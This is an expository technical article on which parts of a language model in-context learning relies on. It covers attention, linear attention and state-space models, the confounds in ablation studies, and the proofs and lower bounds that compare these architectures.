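# Which Parts of a Language Model In-Context Learning Depends On

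## In-context learning, the parts of a model, and what an ablation can show

In-context learning (ICL) is a language model's ability to get better at a task by using examples or other information in its prompt, without changing its weights, the numbers fixed during training. The term became common with GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that could translate or answer questions after a few worked examples. GPT-3 is a transformer, a network built around an operation called attention, and most early ICL researchers assumed that models would use attention. Many newer language models replace some or all of their attention with parts that need less computation, and whether these models can still learn in context depends on which parts ICL needs.

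In associative recall, a model has to return the value that was paired with a given key earlier in the prompt. For example, given the sequence a, 1, b, 3, c, 2, b, it should produce 3, because 3 came after b earlier. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, describe this task as the simplest form of ICL. They draw a new random pairing for every prompt, so the weights cannot hold the answer and a model that succeeds must have used the prompt. It is much harder to show that a large model trained on web text got its answer from the prompt. A few examples of countries and their capitals may teach such a model something, or they may only point it to facts already in its weights.

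### Three measures

Few-shot accuracy is the share of queries that a model answers correctly after a few worked examples in the prompt. For instance, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) gives a model ten input-output pairs followed by one new input, and averages accuracy over 19 language tasks with 100 prompts each.

Token-loss difference needs no task at all. A model's loss on a token (a word or piece of a word) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Loss usually falls as a text goes on, since there is more context to predict from. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compare the 500th token with the 50th. Written so that a higher number is better, the measure is

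$$D = L_{50} - L_{500},$$

averaged over many texts. Olsson and colleagues chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily: the 500th token is near the end of a 512-token context, and by the 50th the language and the kind of document are clear. They acknowledge that the measure does not isolate any particular behaviour. A model can score well by following the topic of an article or repeating a surname from its first paragraph. And because the measure is a subtraction, a model that gets worse at the 50th token and stays the same at the 500th will appear to have improved.

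Many studies of small models measure error on synthetic regression. The experimenter draws a hidden vector $w$ and random points $x_i$, computes $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, and gives the model $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_n$. The score is the squared difference between the model's output and the true $y_n$. This score can be compared with that of a standard statistical method, as Lee and colleagues do with ridge regression, which fits a linear function to the same examples. The drawback is that the task is far from language, since such a model takes vectors as input and may never have been trained on text.

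Different measures of ICL can depend on different parts of the same model. Yin and Steinhardt found, for example, that few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference depend on different attention heads. A claim that ICL depends on some part is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

### The parts and what each one does

A language model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something and adds the result to the vector. The running total for a token is its residual stream. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a transformer layer does this:

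$$z_t^{l} = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}$$

Here $z_t^l$ is the stream for token $t$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the output of attention, and $m$ is the output of the feed-forward layer. Since layers only add to the stream, layer 20 can still use what layer 2 added. A model's depth, which is its number of layers, limits how many times in a row it can build on its own intermediate results.

Softmax attention is the part that moves information between tokens in a transformer. Learned matrices turn each token's stream into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For token $t$ the layer compares the query with every key so far and takes a weighted average of the values:

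$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i, \qquad a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The exponential and the division together are the softmax function. They make the weights positive and make them sum to one, and they also make the choice sharp, because a key that scores moderately higher than the rest takes most of the weight. One set of query, key and value matrices is a head. A layer runs many heads side by side and mixes their outputs.

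Two heads in successive layers are enough to solve the opening prompt. The earlier head copies information from each token to the next, so the stream at 3 also records that the previous token was b. The later head, which Olsson and colleagues call an induction head, compares its query at the final b with those records, finds the position that followed an earlier b, and copies the 3. Induction heads form in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one, which is the simplest reason to count depth among the parts ICL may need.

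To make these comparisons, a transformer has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the key-value cache. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the number of comparisons needed to process a prompt grows with the square of its length (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*).

Linear attention removes the softmax. In its plainest form the output becomes

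$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\, q_t .$$

The expression in brackets does not contain the query. The model can therefore keep it as a running total and throw the individual tokens away:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t\, q_t .$$

The matrix $S_t$ is a recurrent state. Unlike the key-value cache, it has a constant size, and the model updates it in place after every token (*Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, 2026). Most current versions also multiply $S_{t-1}$ by a number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 before each addition, so that old material fades. *SinkState* (2026) describes later designs as variations on this forgetting step that do not change the write, $v_t k_t^{\top}$.

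The opening prompt shows what the compression costs. Suppose the state holds the three pairs, with the values for 1, 3 and 2 stored under the keys for a, b and c. Reading it with a query equal to $k_b$ gives

$$v_{3}\,(k_b \cdot k_b) + v_{1}\,(k_a \cdot k_b) + v_{2}\,(k_c \cdot k_b),$$

where the subscripts on $v$ are the symbols in the prompt. If the three keys are at right angles to one another, the last two terms vanish and only the value for 3 is left. But a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles. With more pairs than that, some of the other values leak into the answer. Softmax attention keeps every pair separate and can still pick one out of a long list, provided that its scores are sharp enough. Tan and colleagues make the distinction in general terms: a fixed-size state may cover the whole of the preceding text and yet not preserve any token as something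 that the model can select individually.

State-space models (SSMs) reach nearly the same recurrence from another direction, the mathematics of dynamical systems. The rule for Mamba-2, a widely used SSM, appears in Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, as

$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \gamma_t B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t .$$

This is linear attention with decay, where $C$ acts as the query, $B$ as the key and $x$ as the value. Both $\alpha_t$ and $\gamma_t$ depend on a step size that the layer computes from the current token. A large step makes the state decay faster and gives the new token more weight, while a small one leaves the state almost unchanged. Older recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, also have a fixed-size state, but they update it with a nonlinear rule.

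Many SSMs place a short convolution before the recurrent update. It is a weighted sum over the last few tokens,

$$u_t = \sum_{j=0}^{w-1} c_j\, x_{t-j},$$

with a small window $w$. It looks like a detail, but associative recall gives it real work to do. In the prompt, the key b and the value 3 sit on neighbouring tokens, whereas the write $v_t k_t^{\top}$ takes its key and its value from the same token. The convolution blends b into the vector at 3, and the layer can then store 3 under b. In a transformer the earlier of the two heads does this job.

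The feed-forward layer applies the same small network to each token's vector separately, so it moves no information between tokens. Its basic form is $m_t = W_2\,\phi(W_1 z_t)$, where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) reports that these layers hold about two thirds of a modern transformer's parameters, excluding the embedding tables that turn tokens into vectors. It also proves that an attention layer acts linearly on its normalised inputs once the attention weights are fixed, and that what each head collects, before its output projection, is always an average of value vectors already present in the context. Attention on its own therefore selects and moves content, and the feed-forward layer is where a transformer can compute a new nonlinear function of a single token's vector.

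Hybrid models combine softmax attention layers with SSM or linear attention layers. Jamba, one of the earlier ones, has roughly one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Such a model has both a cache and a recurrent state, and a layer of either kind can use what the other kind has written to the residual stream.

### Four claims about need

The sentence "ICL needs attention" can express several different claims, and the evidence that supports one of them may be worthless for another.

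The weakest claim in this area is that a part is sufficient, meaning that some model built with it can do the task. Researchers can prove this by construction, which means writing down weights that work, or by training a model that succeeds. A construction doesn't show whether training would find those weights, which may be the more important question for someone choosing an architecture.

A much stronger claim is that the part is necessary for any model. Experiments can refute this claim but cannot establish it. Lee and colleagues trained thirteen architectures, including recurrent and convolutional networks with no attention, and all of them learned the easier versions of the tasks, which showed that ICL is not unique to transformers. If the recurrent networks had failed, that would have settled little, because another training setting might have worked. Some of their better scores came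 from a few lucky settings and were hard to reproduce. Establishing the claim requires a lower bound, which is a proof that every model without the part, up to some stated size or depth, must fail on some prompts. Such a proof applies only to the task and the class of models in the theorem.

The claim that a part is necessary within one design falls between these. To test it, researchers retrain the model without the part and keep everything else as similar as they can. For example, Lahoti and colleagues report that designers had thought the short convolution essential to recurrent language models. Their own model, Mamba-3, adds a term from the previous token to the update, $\beta_t B_{t-1} x_{t-1}$, which amounts to a convolution over two tokens inside the recurrence. With that term and some learned biases, Mamba-3 could do without the separate convolution. The older designs may well have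 needed it, but having some way to combine neighbouring tokens seems to matter more generally, and more than one component can do this.

The last kind of claim is that a given trained model relies on a part. Researchers test this by disabling the part after training, without retraining the rest of the model. A large drop in performance shows that the model relies on the part, but not that a model trained without it would have failed, because a model that has a part such as attention throughout training can learn to route the task through it even if it could have learned the task another way. Work on the internals of trained models uses "necessary" and "sufficient" in this local sense, to describe one network with one set of weights. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applies the words to a circuit, a small set of components responsible for some behaviour. A circuit is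 necessary if removing it degrades performance, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour alone.

### Confounds when a model is retrained

Ndubuaku and colleagues point out that deleting a model's feed-forward layers also changes the number of parameters, the compute spent on each token and the number of nonlinear steps. In their 20-layer model, the deletion removes 72 percent of the parameters, from 87 million down to 24 million. A standard transformer with 24 million parameters has only 4 layers. It uses about half as much training compute per token as the 20-layer attention-only model and has a different number of nonlinear steps. No single comparison is fair on all three quantities, so they run a separate control for each.

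Training settings are a less obvious source of error. In the same study, the best learning rate for the standard transformer was twice that for the attention-only model under one of the two optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights). If a team had tuned one architecture and reused its settings for the other, the measured difference would have combined the effect of removing the part with the effect of unsuitable settings.

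Depth is also hard to isolate, because a deeper model normally has more of every component. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) addresses this by fixing the total amount of attention. It compares a model that has $M$ layers, each with a single very narrow head, to a model that has one layer with $M$ such heads. The deep model still has $M$ feed-forward layers while the shallow model has one, so the comparison changes both depth and the number of feed-forward layers. A third model, with one layer, $M$ heads and no feed-forward layer, helps to show how much a single feed-forward layer contributes, but it doesn't separate those two changes.

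### Confounds when a trained model is ablated

Ablating a component after training means replacing its output, and the result depends on the replacement. If $A(x)$ is the output on prompt $x$, zero ablation substitutes a vector of zeros, mean ablation the average of $A$ over many prompts, and resample ablation $A(x')$, where $x'$ is another prompt chosen at random. Counterfactual ablation uses the output from an edited copy of the prompt that lacks only the relevant information, such as the same sentence with different names.

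Zero ablation is the simplest kind of ablation and the easiest to misread, because the later layers were trained with a component whose outputs fell in a certain range, and zero may lie far outside it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage: deletion, which is the loss of information about the prompt, and spoofing, which is the harm done by the replacement itself. The replacement may resemble the output for some other prompt, or it may conflict with the rest of the network in a way that never occurred in training. To isolate deletion, they search for the constant output that does the least harm. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a transformer from 2019, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. For the median component, the extra loss under the best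 constant was 11.1 percent of the extra loss under zero ablation, 17.7 percent of that under resample ablation and 33.0 percent of that under mean ablation. The best constant is bound to come out lowest on average, but the size of the difference is surprising. Since a constant carries no information about the prompt, most of the damage usually attributed to a missing component came from the replacement.

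Mean ablation is gentler, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing an output with an average deletes only the information that varies across the averaged prompts. This limitation matters especially for ICL. If a head's output encodes which task the examples demonstrate, an average over prompts for that one task would preserve the encoding, and the head would seem unimportant. Yin and Steinhardt study such heads, called function-vector heads. Their average output over a task's prompts can restore correct answers when inserted into a prompt with scrambled examples. For their ablations, Yin and Steinhardt average over a collection of tasks.

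Other parts of the model can also make up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues disabled single attention layers in a transformer with 7 billion parameters. In one example, disabling attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) returns to GPT-2 small and the task of naming the recipient. Three heads are largely responsible for writing the right name, but removing all three changes the model's margin in favour of that name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Someone who ablated only the three main heads would wrongly conclude that they hardly mattered. Removing the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the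 sum of the individual effects. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds compensation for many individual heads across ordinary text, but it is rarely complete, and removing a head usually still has a small but noticeable effect.

It is less clear that anything "steps in" when a component goes missing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were already at work, pushing against the main signal, and that an ablation merely relieves them of something to oppose. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of a signal that helps a model judge statements true or false, from $+1$ (normal) through 0 (absent) to $-1$ (reversed). The contribution $E_r$ of a later unit $r$ followed a straight line,

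$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

with a slope reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81 units they tested across four models. For 52 of those the slope was negative, so the unit opposed the signal while it was present and eased off as it weakened. A component that switched on only after a failure would have given a bend rather than a line. The evidence comes mainly from one kind of true-or-false question, and it may not carry over to ICL. If it does, zero, mean and resample ablation remove different amounts of signal, and two studies can report different effects for the same component without either having made a mistake.

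A small effect after an ablation is thus weak evidence that a part is unused. A large effect is also ambiguous, because removing any sizeable piece of a network may damage everything the network does. The usual control is to compare the effect with that of removing a random set of components of the same number and type. Li and Subramani did this for circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, on six tasks in five models, and for most tasks the circuit mattered more than the random set. But removing the circuits for other tasks lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. A part can therefore matter more than a random set and still be used for many tasks. For ICL, the corresponding check is whether the same ablation also harms tasks the model can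 do without examples.

Categories of components also overlap. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads tend to score well above the average head on their measure of function-vector behaviour, and that function-vector heads score high on induction. Removing the strongest induction heads therefore also removes some of the function-vector mechanism. To limit this, they spare the top 2 percent of heads of one type whenever they ablate the other.

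## What proofs show about attention, recurrent state and feed-forward layers

A proof about an architecture covers every setting of its weights, so the result doesn't depend on the learning rate or on luck in training. But the constructions and lower bounds for in-context learning usually concern models much simpler than real language models, and much simpler tasks.

### Linear attention can take a step of gradient descent

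The best-known construction concerns synthetic regression, in which the labels are $y_i = w \cdot x_i$ and the new input is $x_q$. A standard way to estimate $w$ is gradient descent. It starts from a guess $\hat w$, measures the average squared error on the $N$ examples,

$$L(\hat w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2,$$

and moves the guess in the direction that lowers the error fastest. From a starting guess of zero, one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

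$$\hat w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \hat w \cdot x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

The last expression is the formula for linear attention, with the inputs as keys, the labels as values and the new input as the query. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) uses this match to design a single linear attention head that carries out the step exactly. The value matrix picks out the label from each token, the key and query matrices pick out the inputs, and the output projection supplies the factor $\eta/N$. The layer also subtracts from each example's label the part the step explains, so another layer can take a further step on the remainder.

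Suppose the hidden rule is $y = 2x$ and the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). One step of gradient descent gives $\hat w = 5\eta$, which is correct if $\eta = 0.4$. With the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), the same learning rate gives $\hat w = 4$, twice the true value. The learning rate is part of the weights, so a single layer cannot adjust it to the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues found that training settles on a rate that works well on average, and that further layers can correct for the spread of the inputs.

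This proves that linear attention is sufficient for a rough form of regression in context, but not that attention is necessary. The sum of the terms $y_i x_i$ is a running total of fixed size, like the state $S_t$ of a recurrent model, so computing it requires neither softmax nor a cache of earlier tokens. In concurrent work, Akyürek and colleagues obtained a gradient step from a chain of transformer layers that included feed-forward layers, so different sets of parts can implement such a step. The linear attention construction also assumes that each input shares a token with its label. In ordinary text they would be in separate tokens, and some other part of the model would first have to combine them. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on this task and found that its weights matched the construction, but they expected such findings to explain only a limited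 part of ICL in full transformers.

### Interference between stored pairs

Regression averages over many examples, which hides a weakness of linear attention that appears when a prompt calls for one exact item. Take two pairs, the key (1, 0) with the value 1 and the key (0.6, 0.8) with the value 3. Both keys have length one, and their dot product is 0.6. Linear attention adds up the values times the keys:

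$$S = 1\cdot(1,\,0) + 3\cdot(0.6,\,0.8) = (2.8,\;2.4).$$

Reading this state with the first key gives 2.8 instead of the stored value, 1. The extra 1.8 comes from the second pair and equals 0.6 times that pair's value, 3.

The delta rule, which several newer linear attention designs use, reduces the leak. Before it writes a pair, it checks what the state already returns for the new key, and it stores only the difference:

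$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

This is a step of gradient descent on the squared error for the newest pair alone, with $\beta$ as the learning rate. After the first pair the state is (1, 0), which returns 0.6 for the second key. With $\beta = 1$, the rule adds $3 - 0.6 = 2.4$ times the second key, and the state becomes (2.44, 1.92). The second key now returns exactly 3, but the update has changed what the first key returns from 1 to 2.44. If the pairs had arrived in the opposite order, that key would have returned exactly 1.

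A softmax attention head that multiplies its scores by 10 gives the two pairs scores of 10 and 6, and weights of about 0.982 and 0.018. The answer is $0.982 \cdot 1 + 0.018 \cdot 3 \approx 1.04$. With the original scores of 1 and 0.6, the weights would be about 0.60 and 0.40 and the answer would be 1.80, so softmax attention also suffers from interference when its scores are small.

The errors in this example come from the write rules, not from a lack of space. The state (1, 3) would return the correct values, 1 for the first key and 3 for the second, but neither rule reaches it in one pass. With a third key, usually no two-number state would return all three values correctly. A recurrent model can therefore fail at recall because of how it writes to its state or because the state is too small, and different proofs cover these two limits.

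### Assembling evidence, maintaining a belief and addressing

The task in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, by Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), combines averaging over examples with exact recall. A model receives a stream of random inputs $x_s$, each a vector of $p$ numbers, and labels

$$y_s = x_{\rho(s)} \cdot \theta + \epsilon_s,$$

where $\theta$ is a hidden vector and $\epsilon_s$ is noise. The routing rule $\rho(s)$ gives the step at which the input behind $y_s$ appeared, which may be the current step or an earlier one. The model has to predict each label before it arrives. The history already contains the right input, but the model may have to find it.

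Arda and colleagues score the whole stream with cumulative regret,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[(g_t - y_{t+1})^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(g_t^{\mathrm{Bayes}} - y_{t+1})^2\big] \Big),$$

where $g_t$ is the model's prediction and $g_t^{\mathrm{Bayes}}$ is the best prediction that the history allows. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the model stays worse than the best predictor by a constant amount on average. If it grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, the average gap shrinks to zero.

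The best predictor has the form

$$g_t^{\mathrm{Bayes}} = x_{\rho(t+1)} \cdot \hat\theta_t, \qquad \hat\theta_t = \sum_{s \le t} K_{t,s}\, x_{\rho(s)}\, y_s .$$

They derive three capabilities from this formula. Assembling evidence means multiplying each label by the input that produced it. Maintaining a belief means weighting these products with the matrices $K_{t,s}$, called the kernel, to estimate $\theta$. Addressing means finding the input that produces the next label and applying the estimate to it. Their proofs cover attention and SSM layers of any width, with residual connections but no feed-forward layers.

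When every label arrives with its own input, $\rho(s) = s$, only the belief is difficult. One layer of linear attention, or of an SSM whose decay is the same for every token, can at best weight a piece of evidence by how long ago it arrived. Such a kernel is called stationary. The ideal weights also depend on how much evidence has arrived so far, so a stationary kernel is always somewhat wrong. (The factor $\eta/N$ in the gradient-descent construction has this defect in a growing prompt, because the weights fix $N$ in advance.) Arda and colleagues prove that no stationary kernel can have regret below about $\zeta\sqrt{T}$ for long streams, and that the SSM reaches this floor as long as its state has at least $p$ entries. Linear attention, which weights everything in its window equally, can do no better than $\tfrac{2}{\sqrt3}\,\bar\zeta\sqrt{T}$. The constants are

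$$\zeta = \sum_i \sqrt{\lambda_i v_i}, \qquad \bar\zeta = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i \sum_i v_i} \;\ge\; \zeta,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the signal in one direction and $v_i$ the variability of a single piece of evidence in that direction. Attention's regret is therefore at least 15 percent higher.

Linear attention does best with a window that covers only a small part of the stream. A window covering all $T$ tokens needs weights of about $1/T$, which are far too small in the early steps, when the model has seen only a few examples. The best window grows like $\sqrt{T}$. In one test setting, with a two-dimensional $\theta$, it is about 72 tokens for a stream of 512, and attention's regret is about 19 percent above the SSM's. The floor applies only to these bare layers, since normalisation and extra depth let both attention and SSMs get below it.

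It may still indicate what practical models learn easily. Arda and colleagues trained single-layer versions of Mamba-2 and of a LLaMA-type transformer, with softmax attention and feed-forward layers, to estimate a quantity from 128 noisy observations. When the quantity was constant, the ideal kernel was flat, and Mamba-2 had 1.9 times the transformer's error. When it drifted, the ideal kernel decayed exponentially, and the transformer had 4.3 times Mamba-2's error. Starting each model from weights that favoured the kernel it had handled worse cut its error on that task by 60 to 70 percent, so both architectures could represent both kernels, and the differences in error came mostly from what each model learned in a short training run.

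If labels arrive late, the model also has to assemble evidence and address. For these cases Arda and colleagues prove a general lower bound,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T \ge \sum_t \|\hat\theta_t\|^2\,(1 - a_t f_t),$$

where the sum runs over the steps before each informative label. The number $a_t$ measures how well the belief implicit in the model's prediction agrees with the best one. The number $f_t$ measures how much of the prediction comes from applying a belief to the correct input. Both lie between 0 and 1, and if either stays clearly below 1, regret grows in proportion to the number of informative labels.

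The simpler kind of delay is positional, with $\rho(s) = s - K$, so each label arrives exactly $K$ steps after its input. A single layer of linear attention then has linear regret at any width and any context length. It has access to the right input but cannot pair it with the label before averaging. A one-layer SSM with fixed decay also fails unless its short convolution spans at least $K+1$ tokens. With that convolution it reduces regret to order $\sqrt{T}$, and attention can do the same with two layers, as long as $K$ is not too large.

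The SSM stores a state of $p$ numbers and the last $K$ token vectors. Attention uses its window both to reach earlier tokens and to average. At any fixed depth, with or without softmax, this window must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ for attention to match the SSM's rate. When delays are short compared with $\sqrt{T}$, the SSM therefore needs less memory, and its advantage grows with the stream's length.

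To test this, Arda and colleagues had models predict the reward from one of 30 options when rewards arrived 16 steps late. They scored performance from 0, for ignoring the history, to 1, for matching the best possible predictor. One-layer transformers stayed below 0.01. A two-layer transformer of width 16 scored about zero with a window of 16 tokens, 0.200 with 17 and 0.895 with 256. Mamba-2 stayed near zero at every state size when its convolution covered 16 tokens, but passed 0.8 with 17 tokens and a large enough state. Counting parameters, cache and state, the smallest transformer to pass 0.8 used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2 to do so, and 2.2 times as much on a variant of the task. However, Mamba-2 needed an unusually wide convolution. The four-token convolution in the same team's kernel experiment could not have bridged the delay in a single layer.

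Content routing removes the fixed delay between an input and its label. Each step carries one of $R$ keys, and each label belongs to the input that came with the previous appearance of the same key. This is associative recall with noise and continuous values. The keys have only about $\log R$ dimensions, so they overlap and again cause interference. Some interference is tolerable when assembling evidence, because wrongly paired inputs and labels are unrelated and average out over the stream. Errors in addressing don't average out, because the prediction depends on one particular input.

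On this task, linear attention has linear regret at any fixed depth, whatever its width and context length. The same is true of SSMs whose gates, the numbers that control decay, are fixed or depend linearly on the token. An SSM can avoid linear regret if its first layer's gates pass through a sigmoid, a nonlinear function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, but its total state has to grow at least like $R/\log R$. Arda and colleagues construct one with two layers and a state proportional to $R$. Two layers of softmax attention succeed with a width of only about $\log R$, which is the exponential advantage in width. The bound for sigmoid gates does not cover SSMs that have them in every layer, such as Mamba-2.

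The tests on practical models gave a similar picture. The smallest sizes that reached a score of 0.8 were:

| Number of keys | Width of the transformer | State entries per layer of Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 16 | 10 | 256 |
| 32 | 12 | 1,024 |
| 64 | 12 | 4,096 |
| 128 | 24 | none, up to 16,384 |

Mamba-2's state grew with the square of the number of keys, faster than the theory requires, and Arda and colleagues attribute part of this to the limited training budget. On an easier variant, Mamba-2 reached 0.8 with 128 keys, but its state still grew quadratically. These figures are best cases, each taken from the best of several runs with an auxiliary training objective that taught the models to pair rewards with their sources.

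A transformer can have a smaller width than a Mamba-2 model and still hold more in memory, because it keeps a key-value cache. With 32 keys, a transformer of width 12 scored 0.808 using a window of 63 tokens, and its cache for that window holds 3,024 numbers. The two Mamba-2 layers in the table hold 2,048 in total.

With softmax attention, 9 of 35 combinations of width and window reached 0.8, but none did without softmax, even though the feed-forward layers remained. Full Mamba-2 succeeded in 8 of 24 combinations, and a version with the same decay for every token succeeded in the same 8. A version that also lacked the nonlinear functions in its writes succeeded in none. So in practice Mamba-2 did not need input-dependent decay for addressing, as long as it had another sharp nonlinearity to select what it stored.

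### Counting the bits in a recurrent state

The limit that comes from size alone has a much simpler proof. Suppose that a recurrent model reads a random string of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$ and then has to repeat it. If the state has $M$ bits, it can take at most $2^M$ different values. Once the model has read the string, its state determines everything it will write, so it can produce at most $2^M$ different answers. There are $D^L$ possible strings, and the probability of an error is therefore at least

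$$1 - \frac{2^M}{D^L}.$$

*Repeat After Me*, by Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), proves that a model needs at least $L\log_2 D - 1$ bits of state to copy at least half of all strings correctly. This bound holds regardless of the number of parameters, the amount of computation per token, or whether the update is linear.

The same counting argument applies to associative recall. With $m$ keys and $V$ possible values for each, there are $V^m$ possible tables. Two tables that differ at some key must leave the model in different states, because a query about that key would need different answers. The state therefore needs at least $m\log_2 V$ bits. This bound depends on the query coming last. If the query came first, the model could ignore all the pairs except the matching one and keep only its value.

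Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) proved in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* that recurrent models cannot retrieve items from a prompt, even with a chain of thought, if their memory grows more slowly than the prompt. Writing out intermediate steps doesn't help because the model computes them from the same state. The proof doesn't apply to a model that can reread the prompt, since it can look for the item after reading the query.

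Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies a string by finding where the last $n$ tokens it wrote occur in the prompt, then writing the token that came next there. It goes wrong only if some run of $n$ tokens occurs twice in the string. For a random string of $L$ tokens from an alphabet of size $D$, the probability of such a repeat is below $L^2 D^{-n}$, which is less than 1 percent for 300 tokens, 26 letters and runs of five. The width this transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

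The transformer's cache grows in proportion to the length of the input, and by the counting argument it has to grow about that fast. The bound shows that copying requires memory that grows with the amount to be copied. Softmax attention is one way to provide such memory, but the bound does not require softmax attention specifically.

The limit may also be far above the length of the prompts of interest. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A model that fails on shorter prompts must be failing for another reason, such as interference or poor training. Counting bits also gives no bound on the number of entries in the state if they have unlimited precision, because a single entry could then encode the whole prompt. Arda and colleagues' bounds on content routing avoid this problem because they count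 the entries and allow each one any precision, but they hold only for particular architectures.

### Lower bounds that assume a hard problem

Computing time also limits what recurrent models and most faster forms of attention can do. They take subquadratic time, meaning at most $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps on a prompt of length $n$ for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, whereas softmax attention takes quadratic time. If no algorithm can solve a task in subquadratic time, none of these faster models can solve it on long enough prompts.

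Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, apply this to document similarity. The prompt lists $n$ documents, each as a 0/1 vector recording which keywords it contains, and the model has to find the most similar or the least similar pair. They also show that one softmax attention head, with a feed-forward network before and after it, can decide whether any two documents have no keyword in common. The head gives each pair a score of $-3\log n$ times the number of shared keywords. The exponential of this score is 1 for a pair with no shared keywords and at most $n^{-3}$ for any other pair, so the model can detect even a single pair with no shared keywords.

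Nobody can yet prove outright that such a task needs quadratic time, so the argument needs an unproved assumption. The headline theorems of Alman and Yu assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). It concerns $k$-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true or false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions with at most $k$ variables each. SETH holds that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $k$ for which this takes at least about $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps, hardly better than trying every choice. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms take

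$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps for every fixed $k$. The exponent is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of $n$, which contradicts SETH.

A theorem with a false assumption no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true, as Lance Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The result on document similarity can instead rest on the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. Under this conjecture, no algorithm can always determine in $N^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps whether any two of $N$ vectors of zeros and ones have no 1 in the same position, even when the vectors' length is a constant times $\log N$.

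The conjecture follows from SETH by a reduction that splits the $n$ variables of a $k$-SAT formula into two halves. For each of the $2^{n/2}$ choices for each half, it creates a vector with a 1 for every condition that the choice fails to satisfy. A vector from one half and a vector from the other have no 1 in the same position exactly when the two choices together satisfy every condition. A subquadratic algorithm for orthogonal vectors would therefore solve $k$-SAT fast enough to refute SETH. The reverse does not follow, and a fast algorithm for $k$-SAT may not help with orthogonal vectors. Chukhin wrote in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (November 2026) that the conjecture remained open and that the new algorithms were not known to help refute it.

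Most of the theorems on document similarity still hold in this weaker form. Alman and Yu state their bounds under either assumption for finding the least similar pair, exactly or approximately, and for finding the most similar pair exactly. Their theorem on finding approximately the most similar pair in a single list is stated only under SETH, although they write that their hardness results follow from either conjecture. They also cite earlier bounds on the time needed to approximate attention itself, by Duman Keles and colleagues and by Alman and Song. Those proofs used SETH, so they no longer support their conclusions as stated. For exact attention, the orthogonal vectors conjecture still gives a quadratic bound, because one attention head can solve the orthogonal vectors problem.

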